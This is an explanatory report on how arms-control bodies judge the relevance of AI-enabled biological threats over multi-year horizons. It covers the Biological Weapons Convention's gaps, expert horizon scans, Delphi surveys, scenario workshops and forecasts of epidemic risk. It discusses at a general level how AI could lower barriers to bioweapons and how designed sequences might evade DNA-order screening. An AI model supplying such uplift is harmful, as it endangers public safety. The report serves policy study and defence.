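# How AI-enabled biological threats are assessed for relevance over multi-year horizons in arms control

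## What are AI-enabled biological threats, and what does the treaty do about them?

An AI-enabled biological threat is a way of causing deliberate biological harm that artificial intelligence makes possible, easier, cheaper or harder to detect. The harm comes from bacteria, viruses or toxins, and the target may be people, livestock or crops. The term excludes accidents in legitimate laboratories. The main international law on the subject is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whose members promise never to make or hold biological weapons. They meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their agreements have to suit the years that follow, so they need a way to judge which AI-enabled threats will still matter in three, five or ten years.

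### Two kinds of AI

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on huge amounts of text. Users can ask them in ordinary language to explain something, make a plan, write computer code or help work out why an experiment failed. Biological AI tools are specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or whole genomes. Some make predictions, such as what shape a protein will fold into, while others design new proteins or stretches of DNA.

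*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes the dangers of language models from those of design tools. Language models spread existing knowledge to more people, while design tools increase the worst harm that a skilled team could do. Together, they could enable more people to cause that greater harm.

The distinction between the two has since become less clear. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) can now run biological tools and laboratory equipment for users who type requests in plain language. Researchers have done little work on how much this helps beginners.

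Language models and biological tools still differ considerably in how far their use can be controlled. Many of the leading language models run on their developers' own computers, where the developer can filter requests or cut off a user. Biological tools come from universities and firms all over the world. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a survey that counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced tools closely and classed 23 per cent, or about 13, as potentially dangerous. Of this small group, 61.5 per cent, or about eight tools, were fully open source, free for anyone to copy and alter. A separate survey of 375 biological tools, which the International AI Safety Report also cites, found safeguards of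 any sort in only 3 per cent.

### What AI might change

The first worry is that AI could enable more people to make biological weapons. Making one takes expertise, and much of this is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Sandbrink expected AI to reduce the need for some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. An AI assistant can pass on undocumented tricks that someone could in principle put into words, and it can stand in for colleagues from other specialities, but it can do little to help with manual skill.

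Analysts use "uplift" to mean how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and concluded that uplift is real but occurs mainly in work done on a computer, and that physical laboratory work remains a substantial barrier.

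AI might also make the agents themselves more dangerous. In the most striking result so far, researchers used genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody has published a comparable result for a new human pathogen. Chan and colleagues stress that predicting a protein's shape, designing a working protein, building a viable organism and producing one that is dangerous to people are separate technical feats, and that an entirely new sequence can still be harmless.

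A third change would come through detection and defence. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences. An AI design tool may produce a sequence that functions like a dangerous one but doesn't resemble it, and a check that relies on resemblance could miss it. Export controls based on lists of named agents have the same weakness. The same AI methods also speed up work on vaccines, diagnostics and outbreak surveillance, so a forecast that counts only the attacker's gains will overstate the danger.

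### Who might act

Lone individuals can gain information and help with troubleshooting from AI, but according to Chan and colleagues they are still limited by their own lack of skill and the difficulty of physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same help because they pool people, money and equipment. Yet Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, failed even though a trained virologist led its science. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped the cult get past some of its mistakes, but acknowledges that it also failed for other reasons. Insiders, who already work with dangerous agents in a laboratory, have passed the checks that would stop a stranger, so safeguards inside an AI model do less to hold them back.

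States already have specialists, private data and advanced laboratories, so their relative uplift from AI may be small, but even a modest improvement can be larger than a novice's in absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult step from 1% to 3%, and a state laboratory's from 80% to 88%. The novice's chance triples while the laboratory's rises by only a tenth, but the laboratory gains eight percentage points and the novice two. Which change matters more depends on how many novices try and on what each actor could do next.

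States also have to want such weapons. The United States kept the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted they would be effective and feared retaliation. Sandbrink worries that better design could make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments that have so far seen little use in them.

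Assessments often describe the threat actor only vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that anyone testing an AI system should first specify the adversary's technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. Developers' own concerns show why this is needed, since they have involved very different actors. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models would help novices. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, would help "moderately-resourced state programs". These statements report what tests failed to rule out, which is weaker than evidence that a model helped anyone. Experts still disagree about whether AI gives more help to people who already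 have the skills or to people who have none.

### What the Convention bans

The distinction between actors also matters in law, because the BWC binds states. Under Article I, each member undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The text, reprinted by the National Academies Press, applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The article also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use. Because it prohibits development, a state can break the treaty long before it has a stockpile.

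The article bans germs according to their purpose rather than by list, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The same bacterium may be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the use of AI makes no difference to whether the Convention applies. A pathogen designed by an AI model and then made for hostile ends is banned just as a natural one would be. A language model that millions of people use for ordinary purposes does not become a banned weapon just because one of them could misuse it.

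In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding praise the treaty's broad definition as future-proof but identify two drawbacks. Intent is hard to prove, which makes it hard to check whether a state is complying. States can also disagree over what the definition covers. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the treaty did not cover insects.

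Other articles cover more than a state's own programmes. Article III forbids members from helping anyone else acquire biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to prevent such work on their territory. The treaty applies to terrorists, lone individuals and AI companies mainly through Article IV, which members carry out through national law. Article X gives members a right to share in peaceful biology, so many of them resist controls that might slow the trade in equipment and knowledge. The treaty complements the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons in war.

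The Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 members and four states that have signed but not joined. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190 members, but the UN's figure fits the order of accession better, since Comoros became the 188th member in February 2025 and Kiribati followed. The few states outside the treaty include Israel, which has not signed, and Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified.

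### What the Convention lacks

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the BWC has no international organisation to implement it. Its Implementation Support Unit, part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva, prepares meetings, collects documents and encourages more states to join. In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference decided to enlarge the unit from three staff to four (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025).

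The treaty also has no verification system, meaning no agreed way to gather and judge evidence on whether states keep their obligations. Talks on a protocol to create one stopped in 2001. A member that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

In 1986, members agreed on a system of confidence-building measures (CBMs), under which they submit yearly returns on their laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work. As of September 2025, the most returns submitted for a single year was 113, from about 60 per cent of members. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a speaker in a United Nations meeting transcript.

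*BWC confidence building measures*, a study of how the system works, concludes that the returns have made no meaningful difference to confidence in compliance, and points to low participation and doubts about accuracy. Anita Cicero and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, in their chapter of UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), add that the forms took shape at the end of the cold war, when the worry was large state programmes. Private firms and universities now also do advanced biology, which overlaps with computing. None of the headings on the forms mentions AI, though Cicero and colleagues suggest that states could use the returns to tell one another about new national rules for it.

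The treaty also lacks a standing scientific body, although members are negotiating one in the Working Group that the Ninth Review Conference set up to strengthen the treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres listed these gaps in a video message to the group on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Whether this leaves the BWC out of date depends on the part in question. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore, argues in the UN's anniversary volume that the treaty's provisions do not comprehensively address synthetic biology. In the same volume, Cicero and colleagues call its prohibitions comprehensive. Both are right if Caballero-Anthony means the treaty's guidance and machinery, and Cicero and colleagues mean the scope of its ban. AI has not created a gap in Article I, but it has added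 to what members need to know to apply it. To find this out, they have four staff and a set of forms that appear voluntary.

### Horizon, relevance and four separate questions

A horizon is the fixed period, such as three or five years, that a judgement about a threat covers. Without one, a claim such as "AI will help terrorists" can never turn out false. Adding "by the end of 2029" lets people check it.

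A threat is relevant if it is likely and serious enough within the horizon to deserve a treaty body's attention. Because severity matters as well as probability, a near-certain but minor nuisance may be irrelevant. Sandbrink rated terrorism with an AI-designed pathogen as low-probability but still thought it worth preparing for, because the result could be worse than anything in nature.

A judgement of relevance depends on when a threat could arise, how likely an attack is, how bad it would be and how long the danger would last. People often answer one of these questions as if it settled the rest. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found in its October update that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", on evidence it called limited and contested. The word "soon" addresses timing but leaves the other three questions open.

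Take the DNA-ordering problem described above:

- **When does the threat appear?** It appears once tools can reliably produce working sequences that the usual checks miss.
- **How likely is it that someone causes harm this way?** The person must also want to, obtain the material, make the agent and deliver it, and each condition lowers the odds.
- **How bad would it be?** A toxin harms those it reaches, whereas a contagious virus goes on spreading.
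- **How long does it last?** It lasts until suppliers adopt checks that look at what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, or until some easier route makes this one pointless.

The last question is the easiest to neglect, but it can reverse a ranking. For example, two threats might be equally severe, each with a 1 per cent chance of use in any year that it exists. The first appears at the start of 2028, and a new defence ends it two years later. The second appears at the start of 2031 and nothing ends it. Over a five-year horizon from the start of 2027, the first has a risk of about 2 per cent and the second about 1 per cent. Over ten years, the first risk is still about 2 per cent but the second is nearly 6 per cent, so the longer horizon reverses the ranking.

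Some AI-enabled threats are likely to last because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose internal numerical settings anyone can download. Users can also remove its safeguards. A company can still withdraw or restrict a model that it runs itself.

### The mismatch of clocks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the Ninth Review Conference was meeting in Geneva. The Tenth is due in 2027 and the Eleventh in 2032.

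AI design tools have advanced considerably within that first interval. In June 2023 Sandbrink described them as limited to proteins with fairly simple, single functions, and placed the design of whole organisms at some indefinite point in the future. In March 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose findings Sundaram summarises, judged that existing tools could not create a virus from scratch and that the data needed to train tools to do so were not known to exist. By February 2026 the International AI Safety Report described the AI-designed phages. Phages are far from human pathogens, so the National Academies' caution about dangerous viruses was not simply wrong, but a reader who took it in 2025 as a guide to the next five years would have had to revise part of it within a year.

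Safeguards become outdated at a similar rate. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap holds, an ability that companies restrict with filters today will be available without them in about a year. This could happen five to ten times in a row between one Review Conference and the next.

The treaty process is slower. By August 2026 the Working Group had met for 52 days over nearly four years, and it decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, records a warning from the group's Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, that members could be waiting until 2032 for results if the Tenth Review Conference merely starts another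 process. He said they may need to find ways for the conference to put decisions into effect at once. The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 to agree a report for 2027. Guterres told it that "technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

The treaty's slow pace does the least damage where its terms are most general. Its ban is based on purpose, so members do not need to rewrite it each time a new AI model comes out. The slow pace causes more trouble for decisions that depend on detail, such as what a state should report, which activities look suspicious and where a small budget should go. Laboratory skill, access to materials and a government's reasons for wanting such weapons have tended to change more slowly than the models, so a five-year judgement based on those factors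 is more likely to last than one based on what a particular AI system can do.

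## How do expert panels judge which threats will matter?

In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a talk to BWC members in Geneva, Boddie (2015) said that assessors of biological weapons rely on expert opinion because there are few historical cases and intelligence is limited. But in unstructured discussions, experts tend to defer to senior colleagues or to the view that seems to be winning. Structured methods are meant to prevent this through rules about who speaks when, who sees whose answers and how the organisers combine the answers.

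Expert panels use horizon scans to identify developments that may become important, Delphi studies to measure how far experts agree on a set of questions, and scenario workshops to work out what to do if a particular future comes about. None of these methods requires a probability of attack, although some panels give one.

### How a horizon scan works

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) documents every step of the scan. The organisers recruited 38 people, half of whom had taken part in a similar scan in 2017, and asked each for two to five issues that were specific, novel, plausible and high in impact. "Gain of function" research, which gives organisms new abilities, was too broad, but a particular change in the rules on genetically modified organisms was specific enough. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues.

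Participants then privately scored every issue from 0 to 1,000, never giving two issues the same score. Because some people use the whole scale and others stay near the middle, the organisers converted each score into a z-score by subtracting that person's average and dividing the result by the standard deviation of that person's scores, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. For example, if a cautious scorer and a bold scorer both average 500, with standard deviations of 50 and 200, a 600 from the cautious scorer and a 900 from the bold one both become a z-score of 2. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41.

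At least two participants, called "cynics", then researched each remaining issue. In October 2019, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge and discussed each issue for about ten minutes. Whoever had proposed the issue stayed silent until three others had spoken. Everyone then scored it again anonymously, and the group did not have to reach a consensus. The group kept 20 issues and sorted them into three time bands: within five years, five to ten years, and more than ten years. Kemp and colleagues did not rank the 20, because a ranking based on small differences in score would have suggested more precision than the method could give.

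The second scores were very different from the first. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had started outside the top 20. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that discussion changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the original scorers missed the workshop, so some of the change may have come from the different group of voters.

The organisers also appointed four devil's advocates without telling the rest of the group. Two proposed more speculative issues, and the other two argued against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative proposals reached the final list, far more than two ordinary participants could expect. This matters for biological weapons because a panel that favours plausible threats will tend to drop rare but very harmful events.

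### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts anonymously answer the same questions several times and see the group's answers between rounds. Kemp and colleagues used a method derived from Delphi, but a standard Delphi study usually starts with a fixed list of questions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. Starting in September 2025, the experts rated how severe each risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it, and could give written reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the unsigned reasons, and could revise their own answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79 per cent).

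For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of answers falling within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60 per cent matching it exactly. With a looser rule, the same answers would have produced more consensus.

A decade earlier, Boddie, Watson and colleagues had applied the method to biological weapons in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). At the time, the US government had paused funding for some influenza experiments until it could weigh their risks and benefits. Boddie and colleagues argued that a security analysis of such research first had to establish how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country and how open legitimate research was to misuse. They surveyed 59 US experts, from biologists and vets to counterterrorism specialists, over two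 rounds. One question was how likely a large attack was within ten years.

The main finding was that the experts disagreed widely. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that participants trained in biology often thought the use of biological weapons less likely than the others did, while those over 50 thought an attack more likely than younger participants did. Overall, participants rated use by states as significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state actors. This is awkward for a treaty that binds states, although a state that is unlikely to use biological weapons could still have a secret programme.

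Boddie reported that 51 of the 59 experts (86 per cent) believed there was a "red line" that research should not cross, but few of them defined it. A diplomat could cite this apparent agreement but would still have no specific limit to write into a text.

### The NTI scans of AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, publishes a horizon scan on AI and the life sciences. NTI published the first edition, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, in March 2026. It draws on published research and on interviews and other exchanges in late 2025 with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. It was meant to describe where the technology would go over the next three years, although its predictions extend to five.

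NTI uses a simpler procedure than Kemp and colleagues. According to its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* page, NTI draws on published and technical literature, contributions from about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group's comments on the draft. The author combines the experts' contributions into a single account, sorted by time, rather than having the experts score a list of issues over several rounds. The table compares the predictions in the first two editions.

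| Period | Winter 2025-2026 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months | AI agents get much better at using biological software, especially for data analysis, but may lag at designing new proteins and organisms. Automated laboratories spread. New protein and genome models need less laboratory testing. More tools accept plain-language requests. The first "closed-loop" systems design, test and refine molecules without a person. | Language models, design tools and agents improve steadily. Agents become more closely connected to laboratories. Further generations of protein and genome models appear. |
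| 2 to 5 years | Language models run biological workflows as well as human experts, or better. Users specify a biological function, and AI designs and makes something that performs it. Models seek out the experimental data they lack. | Models design molecules, test them and retrain on the results in a continuous automated cycle, which may remove the need for laboratory expertise. |

The later period, counted from the interviews, runs from about the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, so most of it falls between the Tenth and Eleventh Review Conferences. Members will have fewer chances to change their approach during that time.

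The experts disagreed about genome models such as Evo, which can write whole genomes for some simple organisms. Some thought these models were revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. The bacteriophage results described earlier could support either view. Evo wrote genomes for 16 working bacteriophages, but about 95 per cent of its 302 designs failed, even with extra training and filters specific to that virus.

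The experts also disagreed about what limits the field. Some said that enough data already existed and that "we just need something smart enough to connect the dots". Others thought biological data were too messy and incomplete for AI to make great leaps. The answer affects what a treaty body should watch. If data are the constraint, a large new dataset gives early warning of a new capability, but if better algorithms are enough, the capability could arrive without that warning.

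The next edition, Teran's spring *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), judged that biological tools had made steady, incremental progress overall. The outlook changed more on other matters. Valuable data were increasingly privately held, which could concentrate the most advanced abilities in a few rich companies and make them harder for outsiders to see. Laboratory automation had not yet brought the transformation some people expected. OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed and carried out 36,000 experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks, but remotely operated "cloud labs" still could not handle the range of tasks that a human researcher can. In a commentary on the scan, Teran noted that early trials had found AI more helpful with computational biology than with novices' laboratory work, as had the review by Chan and colleagues.

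Interviews for the spring scan ended at the start of April 2026. Within weeks, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Teran then added a supplement on "step-changes" in language models. Both models made meaningful gains on biology tests, although the most striking jump was in cybersecurity. The main text does not cover these developments.

NTI repeats the scan every six months because new abilities often appear in product launches and unreviewed papers before they reach journals, and policymakers who wait for firm conclusions may act on outdated ones. Each time, NTI invites earlier participants back and adds new ones, which helps show whether different results reflect a change in outlook or only a change in the panel. On this schedule, about ten scans would appear between consecutive Review Conferences.

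The scans forecast what the technology will be able to do. In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran compares them to a weather forecast that others can use to build a risk assessment. The scans help estimate when a threat could appear, but they don't help answer the other questions that determine its relevance.

### Separating what AI can do now from what it may do later

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) assesses what existing biological tools can do and lists developments that should prompt a reassessment. It does not try to predict when future capabilities will arrive.

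A 2023 US executive order called for the study. The committee held public meetings between August and October 2024, reviewed the literature and heard from experts. It studied tools trained on biological data and considered general chatbots only as a possible way of operating those tools. The committee saw no classified information, so the National Academies state that the report "is not intended to be a threat assessment".

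For the present, the committee examined three possible misuses, from the simplest to the most complex:

- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably be local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more harmful.** Tools might predict a few relevant features. They lacked enough data, and the interactions that make a pathogen dangerous were hard to model.
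- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** As noted earlier, the committee found neither tools nor training data for this.

In all three cases, someone would still have to make the agent in a laboratory, and AI design did not necessarily make that easier. The committee thought that better automated laboratories might change this.

For the future, it recommended an "if-then" strategy, which doesn't require predicting when new datasets or AI abilities will appear. If researchers assemble a dataset of concern, governments should check whether models trained on it gain a particular ability. If they do, governments should look for signs of misuse and reassess the risk. For example, if researchers compile large collections of viral sequences linked to records of how outbreaks spread, governments should check whether AI can predict transmissibility.

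An if-then strategy also has weaknesses. The committee treated data as the leading indicator of new abilities, but NTI's experts disagree about whether existing data are already sufficient. If they are, monitoring datasets will give too little warning.

The other difficulty is that the triggers' wording is open to interpretation. One of the committee's triggers is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning a new virus able to copy itself. A strict reader could say that Evo's bacteriophages do not meet this threshold, because a success rate of about 5 per cent is not predictable and new versions of a known virus are not designs from scratch. Another reader could say that the threshold has been crossed, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. Governments that adopt such triggers need to agree in advance on what would count, or they will argue about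 definitions when they should be reassessing the risk.

### What scenario workshops add

Scenario planning assumes that nobody knows which future is most likely. The organisers pick a few uncertainties that would make a large difference, build contrasting futures from them, and ask how well each proposed measure would work in every one. They look for measures that would be worth having in all or most of those futures.

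Suppose that in one future the best biological AI stays on company computers, and in another anyone can download it. Rules on whom companies may serve would help in the first future but do little in the second. Better outbreak surveillance would help in both, because it works the same way whichever tool the attacker used. A government could therefore fund surveillance without agreeing on which future is coming. It might still want the company rules, but it would know that they depend on the best AI staying on company computers.

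RAND, a US research organisation, and its European arm have applied related methods to AI and biology. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop they ran with NTI in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 experts filled in questionnaires beforehand, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and ways to cooperate.

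The participants recommended relying less on broad scenarios and more on specific, measurable signs of risk. Like the National Academies committee, they favoured if-then rules that tie a concrete trigger to a response chosen in advance. RAND's summary lists scenario planning as only one of eight proposed actions. Governments can combine the two approaches by using scenarios to choose a response and a measurable trigger to decide when to use it.

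RAND has also run exercises in which participants act within a scenario. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) took 119 officials, analysts and other experts through the same scenario in ten sessions. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' advice depended heavily on whether they thought AI merely strengthened existing threats or changed their nature. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them.

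Participants named surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. Every session began with a pandemic, so this is useful advice for pandemics but does not show that surveillance would also come first if the threat were a toxin. Testing a measure properly takes several different scenarios, including some in which the measure ought to fail.

*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 workshop in Washington that gave more weight to how protective measures might fail. Its 22 participants worked in small teams to design measures and identify each one's dependencies, possible failures and trade-offs. A list like this can stay useful after a forecast goes out of date, because a government can use it to see which assumptions to recheck.

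### Who is on the panel

The results of all these methods depend on whom the organisers invite. The 2015 Delphi panel was entirely American. The Paris workshop drew its participants from advanced industrial economies. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79 per cent of participants came from Europe or North America. Kemp and colleagues recruited more widely, from six continents, but most participants had a background in developed economies, and the workshop lost those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia.

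A geographically narrow panel is a political as well as a scientific problem for the BWC. Member states that resist security controls because they fear losing access to peaceful biology have reason to question a threat list drawn up mainly in countries that already have that access. Such a panel may also know too little about laboratories, crops and diseases elsewhere.

The mix of professions on a panel also matters. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticised many US assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect what terrorists can do. A panel of AI developers can say what a model can do, but may know little about why groups with money and trained staff have failed. Intelligence analysts, on the other hand, had only limited, ad hoc contact with scientific advisers. Invited professors gave presentations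 on AI at the 2024 trial of a BWC scientific advisory body in Trieste (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024).

Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves, and acknowledge that those who answer surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This kept out uninformed guesses, but people who choose to specialise in a danger may be especially inclined to think it serious.

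### What a time band means

Experts can interpret "relevant within five years" in several ways. It could refer to when a technology is first demonstrated in a laboratory, when ordinary users can rely on it, or when an attack becomes likely. For a treaty body, it could also refer to when members must start work on a safeguard to have it ready in time. Suppose a capability will become dangerous in 2032 and an effective safeguard takes four years to negotiate and introduce. In a 2027 scan, two experts who agree on these facts could still give different answers, because one counts the five years until the capability becomes dangerous and the other counts the one year until work on the safeguard must start.

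The section headings in the scan by Kemp and colleagues group issues by when they will be "most relevant", but the summary table describes the same time bands as a "likely timeline for realisation". These dates can differ, so the bands are ambiguous. For example, Kemp and colleagues placed the replacement of oil-based materials with biological ones under "more than ten years", though they noted that some of these biological materials were already on sale. That band makes sense if it refers to widespread use, but not if it refers to first appearance.

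The NTI scans show how a small difference in definition can move an item to a different time horizon. The winter edition put "closed-loop" discovery systems 6 to 18 months away, while the spring edition put "lab-in-the-loop" models 2 to 5 years away. The lab-in-the-loop version is more ambitious because it also retrains the AI model on each set of results. In the commentary, Teran still expected closed-loop systems in the coming months. Anyone comparing only the labels could mistakenly conclude that progress had slowed.

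A forecast with a clear time band can still be wrong. In 2017, the earlier bioengineering scan put adaptable vaccine platforms for new pandemics more than ten years away. By May 2020, many COVID-19 vaccine candidates used platforms first developed for other diseases. The pandemic brought funding and urgency whose timing no panel could have predicted. Panels should therefore state both when they expect a development and what event would make it arrive sooner.

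### What averaging hides

If ten experts all give a threat 500 out of 1,000, the average is 500. If five give it 100 and five give it 900, the average is still 500, but the panel is deeply divided. A government might plan for a moderate threat in the first case, and in the second try to find out what half the panel knows or assumes that the other half does not.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", the middle of the scale, but that experts differed sharply over how much weight to give to catastrophe. For biological weapons, this disagreement may be more informative than the average, because much of the concern is about the worst cases. The severity ranking also needs careful interpretation, because the five highest average scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

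Broad categories also hide differences between the threats they group together. Participants named "weapons and cyberattacks" among their top three concerns more often than any other risk, although only 26.8 per cent did so. The category includes computer viruses, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear arms, so a BWC delegate cannot tell from this figure how worried the panel was about biological weapons.

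The bioengineering scan had a different problem, because it combined plausibility, impact and novelty in a single score. Kemp and colleagues considered asking for three separate scores but decided that the extra work would bring little benefit. A combined score may be reasonable for finding neglected issues, but it is less suitable for setting treaty priorities, because a familiar threat such as anthrax would lose points for novelty even though it is as dangerous as before. A treaty body that used such a list to rank threats could neglect the ones it already knew about.

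Publishing individual answers helps readers see how many experts held each view. Kemp and colleagues released all their anonymous score sheets, so anyone can check whether an issue had broad support or a few enthusiastic backers. The NTI scans describe disagreements in words such as "some" and "others", so a reader cannot tell whether two or ten of the 21 experts doubted the importance of genome models.

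## How are probabilities put on the threats?

Experts can agree that a threat deserves attention without estimating its probability, but a treaty body needs an estimate to compare a rare epidemic with a smaller, more common danger, or to work out how much a safeguard would lower the risk. Researchers have tried two approaches: asking forecasters for the probability of the whole event, and breaking the event into steps whose probabilities can be multiplied.

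### Asking forecasters directly

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one or the other. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That figure includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the experts' estimate for attacks alone would be lower.

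The participants then made conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event or capability comes about. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, describes 13 scenarios in which language models had reached a particular ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate for 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The median was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus.

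The institute also asked how far two safeguards would bring the risk back down. The first would require companies to keep their most advanced models on their own computers and protect them against "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The second would require companies that sell made-to-order DNA in the major economies to screen both customers and orders. With both in place, the median for the influenza scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. Summaries of the study often compare the 0.4% with the 1.5% instead, but the 1.5% is not for that scenario. The safeguards removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the baseline risk, or about nine-tenths.

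Conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reaches the virologists' score, cannot consistently think AI is more than 20% likely to reach it, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. Most participants did think it unlikely, expecting AI to reach the score only after 2030, but a model turned out to have done so by April 2025. By the time the study came out in July 2025, the best estimate of the 2028 risk based on the panel's figures was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

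### How widely the answers differ

A median, like an average, doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. The institute's chart puts a 95% confidence interval around each median, but the interval shows only how precisely the survey estimated that median. Individual answers can be much further apart.

A later survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with a trial of whether language models help novices in the laboratory. They asked for the probability of an outbreak in 2028, caused deliberately or by accident, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% (one in 20,000) or less and another quarter said 1% or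 more, so even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range.

With a spread this wide, the method of combining the answers makes a large difference. If three forecasters say 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, their median is 0.3%, their ordinary average is 0.44%, and their geometric average (the cube root of the three answers multiplied together) is 0.11%. A government could present any of these three figures as the panel's view, although the highest is about four times the lowest.

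The trial found that language models gave novices no significant help. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing this result and having seen each other's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed. Parry and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the new information built consensus. Some forecasters may also have moved towards the group because they had seen its predictions, a familiar effect in Delphi studies.

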